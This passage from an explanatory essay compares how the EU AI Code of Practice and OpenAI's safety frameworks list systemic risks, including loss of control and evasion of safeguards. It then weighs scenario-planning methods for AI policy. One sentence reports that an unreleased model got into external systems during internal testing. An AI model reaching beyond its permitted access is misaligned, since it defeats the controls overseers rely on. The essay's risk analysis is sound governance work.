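- *Harmful manipulation*: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

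Companies also have to look for other risks. They start from the Code's five broad types (risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole), which sometimes overlap. They list the risks that could stem from the model, examine the nature and sources of each, and decide which are systemic. The Code's examples include major accidents, concentration of power and harm to non-human welfare. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.

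The search could turn up dangers that most published lists miss. For example, the Code's possible sources of risk include models that collude or conflict with other AI systems. But companies look for risks "stemming from the model", so they can easily overlook gradual disempowerment. If hundreds of AI systems together displace people from the economy, each provider can truthfully say that its own model made little difference.

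For every systemic risk it identifies, a company must then develop scenarios in which the risk might materialise, though the Code lets it choose an appropriate number and level of detail. The company's risk models must build on these scenarios, and its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenarios would be. A company can also skip outside evaluations of a risk if its new model is about as safe as an earlier one. One condition is that the company foresees no materially different scenario for the new model, so a company that thinks of fewer scenarios may end up doing less testing.

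Under the Code, companies also have to decide whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, with a margin for uncertainty, besides judging each risk. They can't do this with a list of risks alone. They may express their estimates as ratings such as "moderate", and there is no obvious way to add up three moderate risks. A sensible company would give unnamed risks their own line in the overall assessment, even if the entry is only a rough range.

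Comparisons with competitors can undermine a limit too. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), companies that signed the Code discussed "marginal-risk" clauses with the EU's AI Office in July 2026. These clauses cover cases where a company might advance its models because a competitor is deploying potentially unsafe ones. The AI Office said companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances. That caution is justified because each company's model could add little to the danger while the total danger keeps rising.

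For each of the four specified risks, a company has to define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if such levels don't suit. The EU's Joint Research Centre also uses the same four risks as examples in its analysis of safety benchmarks. The specified risks are therefore likely to attract more tests, and the results will make it easier to justify keeping them on the list.

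### What companies track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a narrower list. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the resulting risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to severe harm, and measuring the capability must make it possible to anticipate that harm. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must also be new, in that people couldn't cause it in the same way without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

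*Research categories* cover capabilities that don't meet these criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI is working on ways to understand and measure these capabilities, and some can trigger extra safeguards when a model is also dangerous in a tracked category.

| Risk in the EU Code | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological in research | Three tiers, mainly for biological and chemical threats |
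| Cyber offence | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Loss of control | Self-improvement tracked; autonomy, self-replication and evasion of safeguards in research | Three tiers, exploratory except for self-improvement |
| Harmful manipulation | In neither list | Named, but without tiers |

The first version of the Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion (the last row), but the April 2025 version dropped it from both lists. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that persuasion should at least have remained a research category. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the new version as a whole, and that some welcomed its clearer risk categories.

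Three months later the EU Code named harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary of how it complies with the Code, includes it. But OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and estimates probability and severity only for the other three. It argues that monitoring after release may work better against influence campaigns than testing before release. This is plausible, because a campaign's success depends on its audience as well as on the model. Still, the Code calls for measurable tiers for all four risks, and the public summary has none for harmful manipulation.

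Other companies' lists have differed too. Convergence Analysis noted that an early version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covered only misuse and AI systems that act autonomously and replicate. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, a few months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. The companies also borrow from one another, so agreement between their lists, like agreement between the official scenario sets, is weak evidence that the lists are complete. OpenAI says that Meta's framework helped shape its five criteria and that some of its reports parallel Anthropic's.

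OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds for the risks it tracks, High and Critical, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Gradual disempowerment might never trigger these safeguards, because it need not cause any "severe harm" as OpenAI defines it. OpenAI says its other safety work covers many lesser harms, but the framework has no threshold that would stop a release over a risk outside both lists.

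General safeguards can protect against some dangers that don't appear in any category. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI tightened its controls after an unreleased model got into external systems during internal testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access. This restriction helps whether a model would have used the internet to attack a bank, copy itself or do something nobody had considered.

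### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

People have used scenarios in business for half a century, but the evidence that they lead to better decisions is thin. Frith and Tapinos (2020) found that most of the literature explains how to do scenario planning and asserts that it works, but little of it shows how particular features of the process produce particular results. Oliver (2023), in *Scenario Planning*, describes the evidence for the successful use of scenario planning in developing strategy as tenuous. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 studies and drew some lessons about how organisations can use scenarios more effectively, but called for further research on a broader evidence base.

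Wright, O'Brien and colleagues say in *Scenario Planning and Foresight* that foresight tools can improve people's mental models and challenge business as usual, but can also narrow what managers expect. A team that has spent two days on four futures may find a fifth harder to take seriously. Scenario planning is supposed to counter biases such as tunnel vision, but Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence for this effect as mixed.

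Success stories don't settle whether scenarios help companies make better decisions. Shell's leaders had already worked through a supply-disruption scenario when the oil embargo came in 1973, but nobody knows what they would have done without it. Companies whose scenarios proved useless have little reason to publicise them. A company that can afford a foresight team may already have better managers, so comparing it with other companies could make the scenarios look more useful than they were.

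*The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2022) argues for testing the methods experimentally. A researcher could give 100 teams the same problem, randomly assign half to work with scenarios and half to discuss it freely for the same time, and have judges score the plans without knowing which teams wrote them. The tournament in which training improved forecasts by around 10% comes close to such a test, but it measured forecasts rather than decisions. Scenario planning is therefore easy to justify when it takes an afternoon, but harder when it takes months of experts' time.

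### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

*Robust decision-making*, a method developed at RAND, reverses the usual order by starting with a plan and ending with scenarios. The analyst has a computer test the plan in thousands of possible futures, looks for what the cases where it fails have in common, and describes those shared conditions as scenarios.

Suppose a government plans to restrict any AI model that can help design pathogens until DNA synthesis firms screen all their orders. The plan fails if, before the screening is in place, somebody publishes a comparable model that anyone can download. The timing of both is uncertain, so an analyst considers 6 to 30 months for the screening and 0 to 24 months for the published model.

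The computer tries evenly spaced combinations of the two delays and other uncertain inputs, such as the number of AI companies. The plan fails in about 72% of the cases. Once the two delays are fixed, the number of companies makes no difference in this model, so the analyst can describe all the failures as cases where publication comes before screening. A workshop might have focused on the number of companies instead.

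The 72% depends on the ranges she chose and on treating every combination equally, so it is not a probability, but it is useful for comparing plans. If the government starts setting up the screening 12 months before the restricted model appears, the share of failures falls to about 28%.

She needs a probability only to decide whether the early start is worth its cost. Suppose it costs €1 billion and prevents €20 billion of damage if the published model arrives in the months it saves. The early start is then worthwhile if the chance of such an arrival is above 5%. Two experts who put that chance at 10% and 40% can agree on the early start without settling their disagreement.

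Like every other structure, this method covers only what the analyst put into it, so if she never considered theft of the restricted AI model, no number of runs will reveal it. Building a credible simulation also takes much longer than writing four stories, and for a subject such as gradual disempowerment, nobody yet knows which equations to use.

### A procedure that combines both structures

An analyst can use a tree to check coverage and a typology to test plans, adding probabilities only where the decision depends on them. The times below are rough guesses for a team of three.

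| Step | Cost | Sign that something has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the decision, the options and who will choose. | Half a day | No possible finding would change the choice. |
| 2. Define the root outcome and period, and build a tree with five to ten leaves, including a residual branch. | Three to five days | Two people put the same future in different leaves. |
| 3. Collect scenarios separately from people in different fields, and cross-check them against the tree. | Two to four weeks | Most of the stories fall in one or two leaves. |
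| 4. Test every option against a few very different stories, and look for conditions that make it fail. | Two days for a workshop, months for a computer model | The favoured option never fails. |
| 5. If the options are still hard to rank, estimate the probabilities that would decide between them. | A few hours per expert, plus a week of preparation | Redrawing the tree changes which option wins. |
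| 6. Choose, and record what evidence would change the choice and when to look for it. | One day, then a day every few months | Important events keep landing in the residual branch. |

In step 1, the analyst has to separate what the decision-maker controls from what she doesn't. Convergence Analysis notes that one actor may be able to change a condition that is fixed for another. An AI treaty is an option for a government that could propose one, but it belongs in a small charity's tree because the charity doesn't control it. If the government's analyst gives the treaty a branch with a 20% chance, she is forecasting her own employer's decision.

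Step 4 comes before step 5 because step 4 is often sufficient. An option that does worse than another in every story is probably a bad choice, whatever the probabilities, though the analyst should check that the residual branch holds no future in which it would do better. If each remaining option does better in some stories and worse in others, the analyst knows which probabilities to ask about. Asking only about those keeps the number of estimates small. Experts who give separate probabilities to a long list of vivid stories may produce a total well above 100%, as Tetlock's did.

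When step 5 is necessary, some experts should get the tree with takeovers divided finely and others the tree with safe futures divided finely. Suppose the first group's average estimate for takeover is 25% and the second's is 13%. If the same option is better at both figures, the analyst can report the range and stop. If the better option changes at 18%, the choice depends on which tree the experts saw. The analyst should report this and look for an option that does reasonably well at both figures.

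In step 6, the Federation of American Scientists recommends asking whether the evidence is likely to arrive in time to change course. A government can restrict a model for a year and then publish its weights, but once it publishes them it can't take them back, however good the evidence it gets a year later. When the decisive evidence will arrive late, a reversible option deserves extra credit, even if it looks slightly worse today.

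Repeating the whole procedure every time a new model appears would take too much work, and workshops are particularly hard to repeat. The analyst should therefore keep the tree, the rejected scenarios and the reasons for rejecting them, so that a colleague can update one part in a day or two. If the colleague can't tell from the records why a branch has its probability, she should estimate it again instead of copying the old number.
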